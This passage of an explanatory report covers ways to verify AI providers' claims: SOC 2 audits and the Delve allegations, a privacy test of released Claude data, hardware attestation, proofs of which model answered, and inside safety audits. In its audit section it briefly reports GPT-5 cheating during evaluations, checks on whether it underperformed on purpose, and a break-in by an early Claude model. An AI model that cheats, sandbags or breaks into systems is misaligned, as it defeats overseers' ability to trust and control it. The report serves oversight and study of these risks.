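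Zeltser also recommends looking closely at the parts of AIUC-1 on safety and society, where a vendor can sometimes meet a requirement with documents alone. Because AIUC-1 covers the agent, Zeltser suggests checking whether the vendor also has ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the organisation around it.

None of this answers questions about training. Suppose a company builds a scheduling agent on top of Claude and the agent passes all 900 tests. The tests may show that the agent keeps one clinic's appointments separate from another's, but they can't show what Anthropic does with the prompts it receives or whether the agent's maker keeps a second copy. The hospital would still need evidence from both companies. Desai's warning that customers can mistake a narrow assessment for a broad endorsement applies to the new package as much as to the old ones.

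### The allegations against Delve

The advice so far assumes that the auditor did the tests listed in the report. In March 2026, a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining certificates such as SOC 2, of helping hundreds of companies get reports without real tests. Delve denies the central charges. As of early December, no regulator or court appears to have published a finding on them.

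In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes as an employee of a company that used Delve's service, drawing partly on leaked reports and a leaked spreadsheet. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them without independent checks. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied minutes for board meetings that never took place and let customers publish a page listing their security measures before they had done any work. DeepDelver says their own company's page listed a penetration test (a simulated break-in) that nobody had carried out.

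According to a summary by Development Corporate, the investigation found identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8 percent of 494 SOC 2 reports.

Delve replied in *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue audit reports. It said that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit, and that similar wording across reports was to be expected because many companies adopt the same standard controls.

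Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded more in a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, had halted automation that interacted with audits, and was offering customers free re-audits. But he rejected the accusation of fraud and said the evidence came from a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences.

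The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. The removal shows that a backer distanced itself from Delve, but it doesn't show that the allegations are true. The AICPA has said it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name, and that it will act against members who broke professional standards. This statement does not confirm the allegations.

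Some of the story is easier to believe than the rest. DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because rewriting them would have taken too long. People seldom invent embarrassing facts about their employer, though an anonymous writer risks less by doing so. Delve probably would not offer free re-audits to every active customer if it had no doubts about the original audits. Neither point establishes that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions or that auditors signed without testing, which would make the reports worthless.

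Customers can partly judge the argument about identical wording for themselves. Two companies using the same kind of software will have similar controls, as Delve says, but risks and tests should differ between, say, a payroll company and a medical chatbot. In May 2026 the AICPA issued guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm breaks professional standards if it fails to respond to each client's particular risks and produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

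The guidance also warns that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to detect the problem. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may compare about five examinations by the same firm, along with earlier reports. A large hospital probably has SOC 2 reports from dozens of suppliers and could make a smaller comparison in an afternoon. If an auditor describes a radiology archive and a chatbot in the same words, with the same ten risks and the same samples, the hospital should ask the auditor what they tested.

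The hospital has good reason to do so, because legal liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

### Imperial College London's test of published Claude data

A narrow audit can be more informative than a broad certificate if its question is clear. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) describes a privacy test of data the company was about to publish. The data came from Anthropic Insights, a research tool that groups Claude's answers about users' conversations into clusters, writes a short description of each, and drops clusters with too few conversations or users.

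Anthropic used the tool for three outside research groups on about 750,000 conversations from April and May 2026, drawn from Free, Pro and Max accounts. The groups never received the conversations themselves, and the published output was only 2,077 rows, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. But even a short description can identify someone. A cluster about a rare illness in a small town, for example, might point to one family.

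Anthropic wrote down what it was trying to prevent in a threat model, a document setting out who might attack a system, what they could use and what would count as success. It counted four outcomes as harms:

- connecting an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- attributing a fact to members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
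- connecting an identifiable organisation to something it had not made public.

The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the tool works, can search anything on the public web, and has access to the most capable AI models. An attack can succeed by narrowing a cluster to a small group of real people, even if it doesn't identify any one of them. Anthropic explains that narrowing a cluster about people who like swimming to twenty real candidates would matter much less than doing the same for people who want advice on ending a relationship.

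Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more if they needed it, to try to identify users or cause any of the other harms. Anthropic reports that the testers identified no users and found no violation of the threat model.

The testers did find one weakness. When many unrelated people use the same software tool with Claude, a cluster's description can include distinctive phrases from the tool. They used such phrases to link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Anthropic did not count this as a violation because the link revealed no person, small group or organisation, and it published the cluster unchanged. It promised to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, to change how Claude writes the descriptions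 so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases, and to run the testers' method on future releases. It also plans to keep using outside privacy testers.

This is good evidence for a modest claim. The testers had the exact data Anthropic planned to release, a clear definition of failure and a reason to look hard, and they found something Anthropic's own staff had apparently missed when checking every cluster by hand. But two weeks is a short time, and someone with a strong motive could spend far more than $1,000.

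Anthropic also wrote the threat model and judged what counted as a violation. It updated the threat model after the test, and the list of harms in the updated version explicitly excludes identifying a widely used tool. The exclusion seems reasonable, but publishing the original version as well would let readers check whether the rule was there before the testers found the problem.

The audit's stated limits matter most for a hospital. The threat model does not cover Anthropic's handling of user data in general, its internal use of Anthropic Insights, or the security of its infrastructure. The testers worked only from the material for publication, so they could not check whether Anthropic deletes chats on time, who can open them, or whether any reach a training set. A doctor who used a personal Pro account that spring can take some comfort that the published clusters are unlikely to expose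 a patient, but the study excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it included no conversations from a hospital on Claude Enterprise.

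## Technical proof from secure hardware and cryptography

A SOC 2 auditor examines a company for a few months, and the company's customers then rely on the report. A developer can also build its service so that a customer's own device checks part of a promise on each request. Secure hardware can support claims that staff can't read a prompt and that the service doesn't keep it. A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer. Apple, Google and Meta use secure hardware for AI features on phones. The cryptographic proofs are still research prototypes, though they became much faster in 2026.

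### How a phone checks a server before sending it anything

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Its purpose, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, is to keep the data in those requests inaccessible to everyone but the user. Suppose a doctor asks an iPhone to summarise a long note, and the phone needs help from a server. In outline, the process works like this:

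1. Before Apple uses a new version of the server software, it publishes the software and adds its fingerprint to a public log. The fingerprint changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software. The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove or rewrite old ones without outsiders noticing.
2. When a server starts, code built into its chip takes the fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it, and so on until everything has loaded. Engineers call this a measured start-up.
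3. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key that is supposed never to leave it. This is remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running, which a distant user can check. The statement also vouches for an encryption key that belongs to this server.
4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprints in the public log. If everything matches, it encrypts the note so that only this server can read it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

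A SOC 2 report shows a hospital how a vendor's controls worked last spring, whereas here the phone checks the server just before sending it the note. If Apple wanted to install software that saved a copy of every note, it would have to list that version publicly, or phones would refuse to send notes to servers running it. The software developer Willison (2024) thought this combination of enforcement and public inspection was the most impressive part of the design.

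The log also stops Apple from secretly running different software for one person. Without it, Apple could sign a version that spies on the user and run it on a single server, and the phone would accept it because the signature was valid.

If a phone can verify exactly which software a server is running, its user can rely on what that software does and doesn't do. Apple requires PCC servers to be stateless, meaning they use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards. It also rules out privileged access to a running server, so an engineer should have no administrator login that would let them read the doctor's note. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds that nobody can widen these access limits while the server is running. These properties are close to the claims "we retain nothing" and "no staff can read your chats", and they give much stronger assurance than a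 privacy policy.

This method is less suited to verifying a promise to delete chats within 30 days. The service has to store the chats in the meantime, and an attestation made on the first day doesn't show whether every copy was deleted by the thirtieth. A stateless server also can't search past prompts for patterns of misuse, and Anthropic kept prompts on its newest models so that it could do this.

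Apple also requires "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker who has taken over one server shouldn't be able to steer a particular person's requests to it. To help prevent this, the phone proves it has permission to use the service without revealing whose phone it is. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) calls this anonymous authorization. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), called non-targetability a "really interesting design idea" that nobody had applied to machine learning before.

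In 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips instead of Apple's own. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* commits Apple to the same requirements and to publishing all the software in the form the machines run. It also says the new system's full protections would be phased in over a summer preview period, so anyone relying on it should check which are in place.

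### What reviewers found at Google and Meta

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips and is designed to give users the same privacy as processing on the phone. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google encrypts the servers' memory, allows no command-line access to the machines that run its AI chips, and routes requests through other companies' relays, which hide where each request came from.

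At launch, outsiders could verify less of Google's system than Apple had promised for PCC. Google's technical brief cited an external auditor's finding that the design met strict privacy and security guidelines, and promised "deeper independent verifiability over time". Users therefore had to trust an audit report for much of what an iPhone is meant to check automatically with PCC.

That auditor was NCC Group, a security consultancy. Its *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall architecture followed by a closer look at selected components. The reviewers found that the timing of the relay's traffic could sometimes reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once that any one person's traffic is hard to pick out. Users have no way to test this assessment, though it may well be right.

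NCC Group (2025) considered its overall coverage reasonable but also noted limits for several components, including the attested link between the front-end servers and the model, the log, and the handling of crash dumps. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. It could contain a prompt, so how crash dumps are handled matters to anyone relying on a no-retention claim.

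Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could summarise messages and suggest replies without giving Meta access to the text. The design requires that any attempt to change the privacy guarantee either make the system stop working or become publicly discoverable (Meta, 2025). The servers hold messages only in temporary memory, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

Trail of Bits examined the system for 12 weeks, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One was that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness. A phone couldn't tell a new statement from an old one, so a server could pass the check by reusing a statement that had been true of a different machine. Other flaws could have let someone identify users when the system changed its keys.

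Meta fixed the vulnerabilities before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Trail of Bits concluded that secure hardware is no "silver bullet", because attackers may be able to exploit any input that the chip doesn't measure. For example, if approved software reads an unmeasured settings file, someone could change the file and alter what the software does without changing the attestation.

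NCC Group spent another 115 person-days on WhatsApp's message summaries and reported 21 findings. According to CyberInsider, it concluded that the system has strong privacy protections but also some critical dependencies and remaining openings for attack. We can't tell from the number of findings whether Meta's system is worse than Google's, because reviewers who spend longer on more code usually find more. But the number of serious flaws does show that a company can try to build a provably private service, hire good engineers and still get the proof wrong. It therefore matters that outsiders reviewed the system and that Meta let them publish their findings.

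### What the user still has to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the key that signs it. For PCC on Apple's own chips, Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", so Apple is vouching for its own servers. Apple could in principle misuse those keys to produce a valid signature for software that a server wasn't running. The phone that checks the attestation also runs Apple's software.

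The version on Google Cloud reduces this problem for the most sensitive components. Apple says that attestations for these components depend on at least two sources from independent companies, so a single dishonest or compromised chip maker couldn't forge one. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept.

The user also has to trust that the published software does what Apple says. The phone can confirm that a server is running version 12, but every check will still pass if version 12 has a bug that writes some notes to disk. Publishing the software lets researchers look for such bugs, and Apple offers rewards for finding them, but very few hospitals could inspect the software themselves.

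Finally, secure hardware depends on physical security. In 2025 academic researchers published physical attacks that broke some of these guarantees on Intel and AMD server chips. The manufacturers replied that they had not designed the protections to resist attackers with physical access to a machine. This limit is reasonable for a product, but it matters a lot here because the company that runs the data centre has physical access to every machine in it. Attestation still gives a hospital strong protection against a hacker or a curious support engineer, but weaker protection against a data-centre operator determined to cheat.

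For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple does not rely on the chips alone. It keeps an append-only record of all the hardware in use, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. Non-targetability also helps, because an attacker who broke into one server would get a random assortment of requests rather than those of a chosen patient.

These three systems serve features on phones, so they don't help a doctor who pastes a note into ChatGPT or Claude in a browser. Anthropic has published a sketch of "confidential inference", which could use similar hardware to protect its model weights and to prove that it keeps users' data private. It called this early research and said it was too soon to forecast what features might result. A hospital should ask its vendor whether attestation covers the exact service it is buying, and whether the hospital's own software checks the attestation or leaves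 that to the vendor.

### How a provider proves which model answered

Cryptographic proofs don't need a trusted chip, but current systems prove a narrower claim. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes one set of weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that those weights generated a given reply from a given prompt.

A customer with the weights could check a reply by running the model again. The difficulty is to check it without the weights and with far less work. Running a model comes down to billions of small equations, each stating that one number equals some combination of others. Call the error in the first equation e₁, the error in the second e₂, and so on, so that a correct equation has an error of zero. The checker picks random multipliers r₁, r₂ and so on, and asks whether

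r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ = 0

If every equation holds, the total is always zero. If even one is wrong, the total is zero only if that equation's multiplier happens to be the one value that cancels the rest. With about 2 billion possible multipliers, the chance of missing an error this way is about 1 in 2 billion, and real systems use much larger ranges. A single sum can replace billions of separate checks.

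The checker still shouldn't have to read all the numbers in the calculation, so the provider commits to them before it knows the multipliers, then answers a series of questions that reduce the big sum to claims about a few entries. An error-correcting code stops the provider from hiding a false number among the entries nobody reads. For example, suppose two numbers define a straight line, and the provider writes down four points on it. Two different lines cross at most once, so changing either number changes at least three of the four points. In a long list encoded the same way, changing any number changes more than half of the entries, so checking a modest number of random entries will very probably expose a cheat. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a recent system of this kind, the checker opens every column of numbers at 153 random places.

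A program derives the questions from a fingerprint of everything the provider has committed to so far, so nobody has to ask them live and the provider can't choose convenient ones.

The opened entries can reveal something about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 of Sable's proofs could reconstruct every weight. A developer that used Sable for a closed model would gradually disclose its weights, so Solberg recommends it only for open models. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by masking the entries, so a verifier can check that the calculation was correct but learns nothing else about the secret numbers.

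### FlashProve

Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare released a zero-knowledge proof system called FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with replies on the way to the user. Statistical tests that outsiders can already run sometimes detect substitutions too, but they can't establish which model the developer itself runs.

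The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. On a single H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, it proved about 110 tokens a second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that proving 1,000 tokens from this model previously took 14.3 hours. That makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast, although some of the difference may come from hardware.

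With FlashProve, a provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. These figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve reaches full speed by handling 24 requests together, and each batch takes nearly four minutes, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. A doctor would read the summary immediately and receive the proof some minutes later.

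Generating a proof for a reply takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A hospital might accept that expense for a few important answers, but not for every summary.

FlashProve also proves less than the headline suggests. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request (about 750 English words), so a long consultation note wouldn't fit. Solberg, who works on a competing system, describes further limits. By default, a proof covers only the model's single most likely next token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Most chatbots choose partly at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that the provider made those choices fairly. A reply also passes if the provider has cut it short.

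A proof requires one exact answer, but ordinary AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. FlashProve therefore proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that this version's most likely next token differed from the standard version's 6.8 percent of the time on one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4 percent on another. A provider that wants its proofs to match its replies has to serve the whole-number version to customers.

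Pogorelec notes that FlashProve has three versions: the design in the technical report, a version in the proof language Lean, and the code that runs. Anthropic has a machine-checked proof that the Lean version is secure, but the company doesn't promise that all three match. A bug in the fast checker could therefore let a false proof through. The release also includes a slow reference checker that the Lean proof covers. The two checkers agreed on every test, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct but doesn't guarantee it.

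### Other proof systems

Several other systems have proved replies from much smaller models. zkLLM (2024) could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focused on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and could prove a GPT-2 run in about 22 seconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a way to split the calculation into pieces and merge the proofs, and reports that this method can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

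Attestable, a start-up with $20 million in early funding, announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels its speed measurements as alpha results from a single H100 GPU.

Sable appeared in the same month as FlashProve and makes different compromises.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | About 32 billion parameters |
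| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Random choices and end of reply | Not checked | Checked |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The speeds come from different chips and models, so they don't show which design is more efficient. For a closed service, the last row probably determines the choice. But Sable shows that a proof can cover a whole reply, including the random choices. The customer supplies a random number that fixes those choices, so the provider can't keep generating replies until it gets one it prefers. Solberg estimates that proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

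Sable's whole-number model also loses some accuracy. On the older of the models that Solberg tested, the whole-number version picked the same most likely next token as the original 86 percent of the time. On two newer models, it scored within 2 percentage points of the original on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A hospital would want to test the provable version on its own notes, since certainty about which model is running may not justify using one that is slightly worse at reading doses.

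### Proving a random sample of replies

A provider doesn't have to prove every reply. If it doesn't know which ones an auditor will pick, it takes a risk every time it cheats. Suppose a provider secretly sends 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor waits until the replies have gone out, picks 0.1 percent of them at random, and demands a proof for each. The chance that any given reply is both swapped and picked is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Over n replies,

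chance of catching the provider = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This comes to about 63 percent after 10,000 replies and about 95 percent after 30,000, a number that a service with millions of users would reach very quickly. Because the provider proves only one reply in 1,000, the extra GPU time is 7 to 9.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that a swapped reply always fails its check. That isn't a safe assumption with FlashProve's default setting, because a cheaper model will often choose the same next token as the real one. If it did so 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching the provider after 10,000 replies would fall from 63 percent to about 18 percent. The auditor would need a mode that checks the whole reply.

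Honest providers could also fail if they serve the standard version of a model and use the whole-number version only for proofs. If the two versions disagree about 7 to 9 percent of the time, as they did on the Wikipedia text, such a provider would fail at least one of ten single-token checks more often than not. An auditor who treated one failure as fraud would accuse a lot of innocent companies. To avoid this, the provider has to serve the version it proves, or the auditor has to allow some mismatches and count them over a larger sample.

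The auditor also has to count a refusal to prove a reply as a failure. Otherwise a provider could prove the honest replies and blame a technical fault for the rest. Somebody also has to keep the prompts, because the provider can't prove a reply without its prompt. A hospital with zero data retention would have to store its own copies and send back the ones chosen for checking, exposing those patients' notes a second time. It could avoid this by mixing invented notes in with the real ones and spot-checking only the invented ones.

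Small customers get little from this on their own. A clinic that receives 300 replies would have about a 3 percent chance of catching the provider in this example. It would do better to rely on an auditor who samples across all customers, as long as the provider can't identify the sampled customers and treat them better.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation each check needs. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, note that full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query even for models with a few billion parameters. They propose checking a random sample of the calculation in a run, which gives weaker assurance about any single reply but could still catch a provider that cheats often. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference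 of LLMs*, build their checks on methods for running a model without showing the provider the prompt. If those methods became fast enough for large models, a hospital could get both privacy and verification.

A scheme called TOPLOC takes fingerprints of the numbers inside the model as it runs, and a checker repeats the calculation to see whether the results roughly match. This takes far less computation than a full proof, but the checker needs the model's weights, so only the developer, or an auditor it trusts with a copy, can check a closed model.

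Secure hardware can also show which model is running, with much less computation than a cryptographic proof, if the attested software includes a fingerprint of the weights. The customer then has to trust the chip again, but that would probably be good enough for most purposes. A provider could add occasional cryptographic proofs to check the hardware.

### What these proofs leave open

A proof of inference shows which model answered a prompt. The proof would still be valid if the provider had copied the prompt into a training set or if employees had read it, so a hospital couldn't use it to check whether its patients' notes were kept private.

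The proofs don't show that a model is safe either. If the committed model recommends a lethal dose, the provider can still produce a valid proof that the answer came from that model. A proof also covers only the calculation it describes, so it wouldn't reveal that a safety filter around the model was switched off, as Anthropic's filters were on its contractor platforms. The provider would have to commit to the filter as well and prove that it ran.

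Someone must also confirm which model a fingerprint belongs to. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and recalculate the fingerprint. The provider of a closed model could commit to a mediocre model, call it the flagship and still produce valid proofs. An evaluator could address this by testing the committed model and publishing the results beside its fingerprint. Customers could then check that the model they use is the one the evaluator tested, which outsiders can't currently do. I don't expect this to replace safety testing, but it would let people notice when the results of a good test are out of date.

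The customer also needs to know the full text that went into the model. Solberg points out that this includes any instructions the provider adds before the customer's prompt, because a proof applies only to the exact text it was made for. Many providers keep those instructions secret, so they would have to disclose them or design a proof that covers them without revealing them.

Developers have their own reasons to build these systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that proofs of inference could help a developer detect insiders who tamper with its models. It also quotes Anthropic's earlier public promise to develop a prototype. The release of FlashProve fulfilled that promise, and anyone can confirm this by downloading the code. This is much easier than confirming that a chat has been deleted.

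### Proofs about training data

To prove a claim such as "we did not train on your notes", a developer would need to prove how it made the model. It would commit to the training data, the training program and the finished weights, then prove that running the program on the data produces those weights. The mathematics is similar to that of a proof of inference, but the calculation is far larger. Proving a reply with FlashProve costs, at best, 70 times as much as generating it. At that ratio, a $100 million training run would cost $7 billion to prove.

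Research on proofs of training is at a much earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long these proofs would take for 14 model designs with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. It timed individual operations on artificial numbers, using one 512-token sequence at a time, then added up the times according to how many operations each model needs. This is useful for comparing methods, but it is far from proving that a company trained a leading model on a particular set of documents.

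Even a complete proof of training wouldn't show the hospital that its notes weren't in the data. To rule out exact copies, the developer can take a fingerprint of every training document, sort the fingerprints and commit to the sorted list. To show that a note is absent, it reveals two neighbouring entries and proves that the note's fingerprint would fall between them. But if the developer had trained on a copy with the patient's name removed, or on a model's summary of the note, the fingerprint would be completely different and the proof would still succeed. The proof would also cover only one model, so the developer could have used the same notes to train another, such as a misuse detector.

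A cheaper method is recomputation. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An auditor picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training for each on the committed data, and checks that the result roughly matches the next saved copy. If the developer used extra data in those intervals, the results should differ, though a handful of notes among billions of documents might change the weights too little for the auditor to notice. The auditor would need the weights, the training data and a lot of computing power, and could get them only with the developer's cooperation.

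## Auditing safety claims from inside the company

Many safety claims depend on someone's judgement of evidence that the developer keeps secret, unlike claims about a training run, which an auditor can check by repeating part of the calculation. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the models. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

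METR's bigger complaints were that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. An outsider who saw only Anthropic's summary of the survey could hardly have spotted the miscount.

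### How an inside audit proceeds

There is no standard procedure yet. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant this kind of access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Their proposals and METR's practice suggest roughly these steps:

1. **Agree on the claim and the criteria.** The auditor and the developer settle which statement to examine, for which models and dates, and what would count against it. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.
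2. **Obtain access.** For a review in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor may also need unreleased models and their reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In return, the auditor has to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers refer to the most sensitive unreleased models only by codename.
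3. **Test.** The auditor runs its own experiments and checks that the results mean what they seem to mean. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the group describes using AI to read GPT-5's reasoning. This helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.
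4. **Compare the evidence with the developer's own assessment.** The auditor looks for conclusions that the developer's data doesn't support, and for relevant evidence that the developer left out.
5. **Draft the report.** The developer gets a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want a formal process for this, so that the developer can't use it to soften the conclusions.
6. **Pass the draft through redaction.** Most developers that share secrets insist on a redaction right, the power to remove material from the published report.
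7. **Publish.** Brundage and colleagues want public reports to give the scope, the level of confidence, the reasoning and any recommendations. The developer's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the version without redactions.

A company preparing evidence for an outsider can find problems before the outsider has read any of it. Casar had asked whether Anthropic's three known hacking incidents were the only ones among the test runs it had reviewed. Anthropic found a fourth outside those runs. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR in August when it noticed a set that its first search had missed. One of those transcripts recorded a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

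Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incident of similar severity. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might never have looked at those transcripts if it hadn't been preparing to share them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can report that they found nothing wrong even if one checked much more than the other. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much each auditor had to take on trust.

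| Level | What the auditor can do | Status and recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and a starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | What the leading developers should aim for soon |
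| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

Most of the evidence in METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. If Anthropic had made an honest mistake in one benchmark, METR might have noticed that the score didn't fit the others. It would have been much less likely to detect a consistent set of false scores.

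An audit has to cover the whole company to catch failures such as the missing biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. An AAL-2 auditor who asked for a list of every way to access the models and checked the filters on each would have had a good chance of finding the gap.

A dishonest developer could leave one route off the list and edit the logs to match. To catch this, an auditor would need evidence the developer couldn't easily fake, such as an independent account of what all the developer's chips were doing. Only an AAL-4 audit is supposed to rule out such deception. A customer who reads about an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit should assume that the auditor was looking mainly for mistakes and exaggeration, and could have missed an elaborate lie.

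Higher levels also take more time and money, because the auditor verifies what it would otherwise accept without checking. But a longer audit is of little use if the developer replaces the model soon afterward. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep audits with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks on whatever changes fastest.

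### Checking a developer against its own framework

A safety framework gives an auditor something definite to check. The easiest way to check it is to compare the framework with dated records, to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised on time and whether the right person approved the release. Anthropic itself reported that it finished tests three days late in 2024, but a reviewer could also have found the delay this way.

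It is harder to judge whether the tests were good enough to justify the decision. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and a reviewer can't determine that by checking dates. They would need the test results, knowledge of biology and probably some conversations with employees who disagreed with the decision. A more thorough reviewer would also repeat some of the tests.

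A reviewer who reports before a release can give the developer a reason to delay it, but will probably have to work in a hurry. An annual review allows more time, but any breach it finds may be many months old.

An outside evaluation may not check compliance. For example, when METR evaluated Opus 5.5, it did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

A developer can follow its own safety framework fully even if the framework is weak. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors compare companies with regulations and the industry's best practices, as well as with their own policies. These outside comparisons matter more now that Anthropic has replaced some of the firm rules in its framework with goals. If the company misses one of those goals, a reviewer can report it but can't say that the company broke a rule.

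### Reviews of a finished document

In the shallowest kind of inside review, an outsider reads the developer's own written assessment. METR published a review of this kind on October 20, 2026. It covered the section of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment, the danger that models act on goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

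Reviewers in this position can find weak arguments and inconsistent numbers, but they will struggle to find an incident that the developer left out. More access to the developer's staff and files helps somewhat. For an earlier review, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

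Anthropic had the right to veto the October 20 review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any of their conclusions. That is good evidence about this review, but a veto still makes published reviews less informative as a group, because readers never see the ones a developer blocked.

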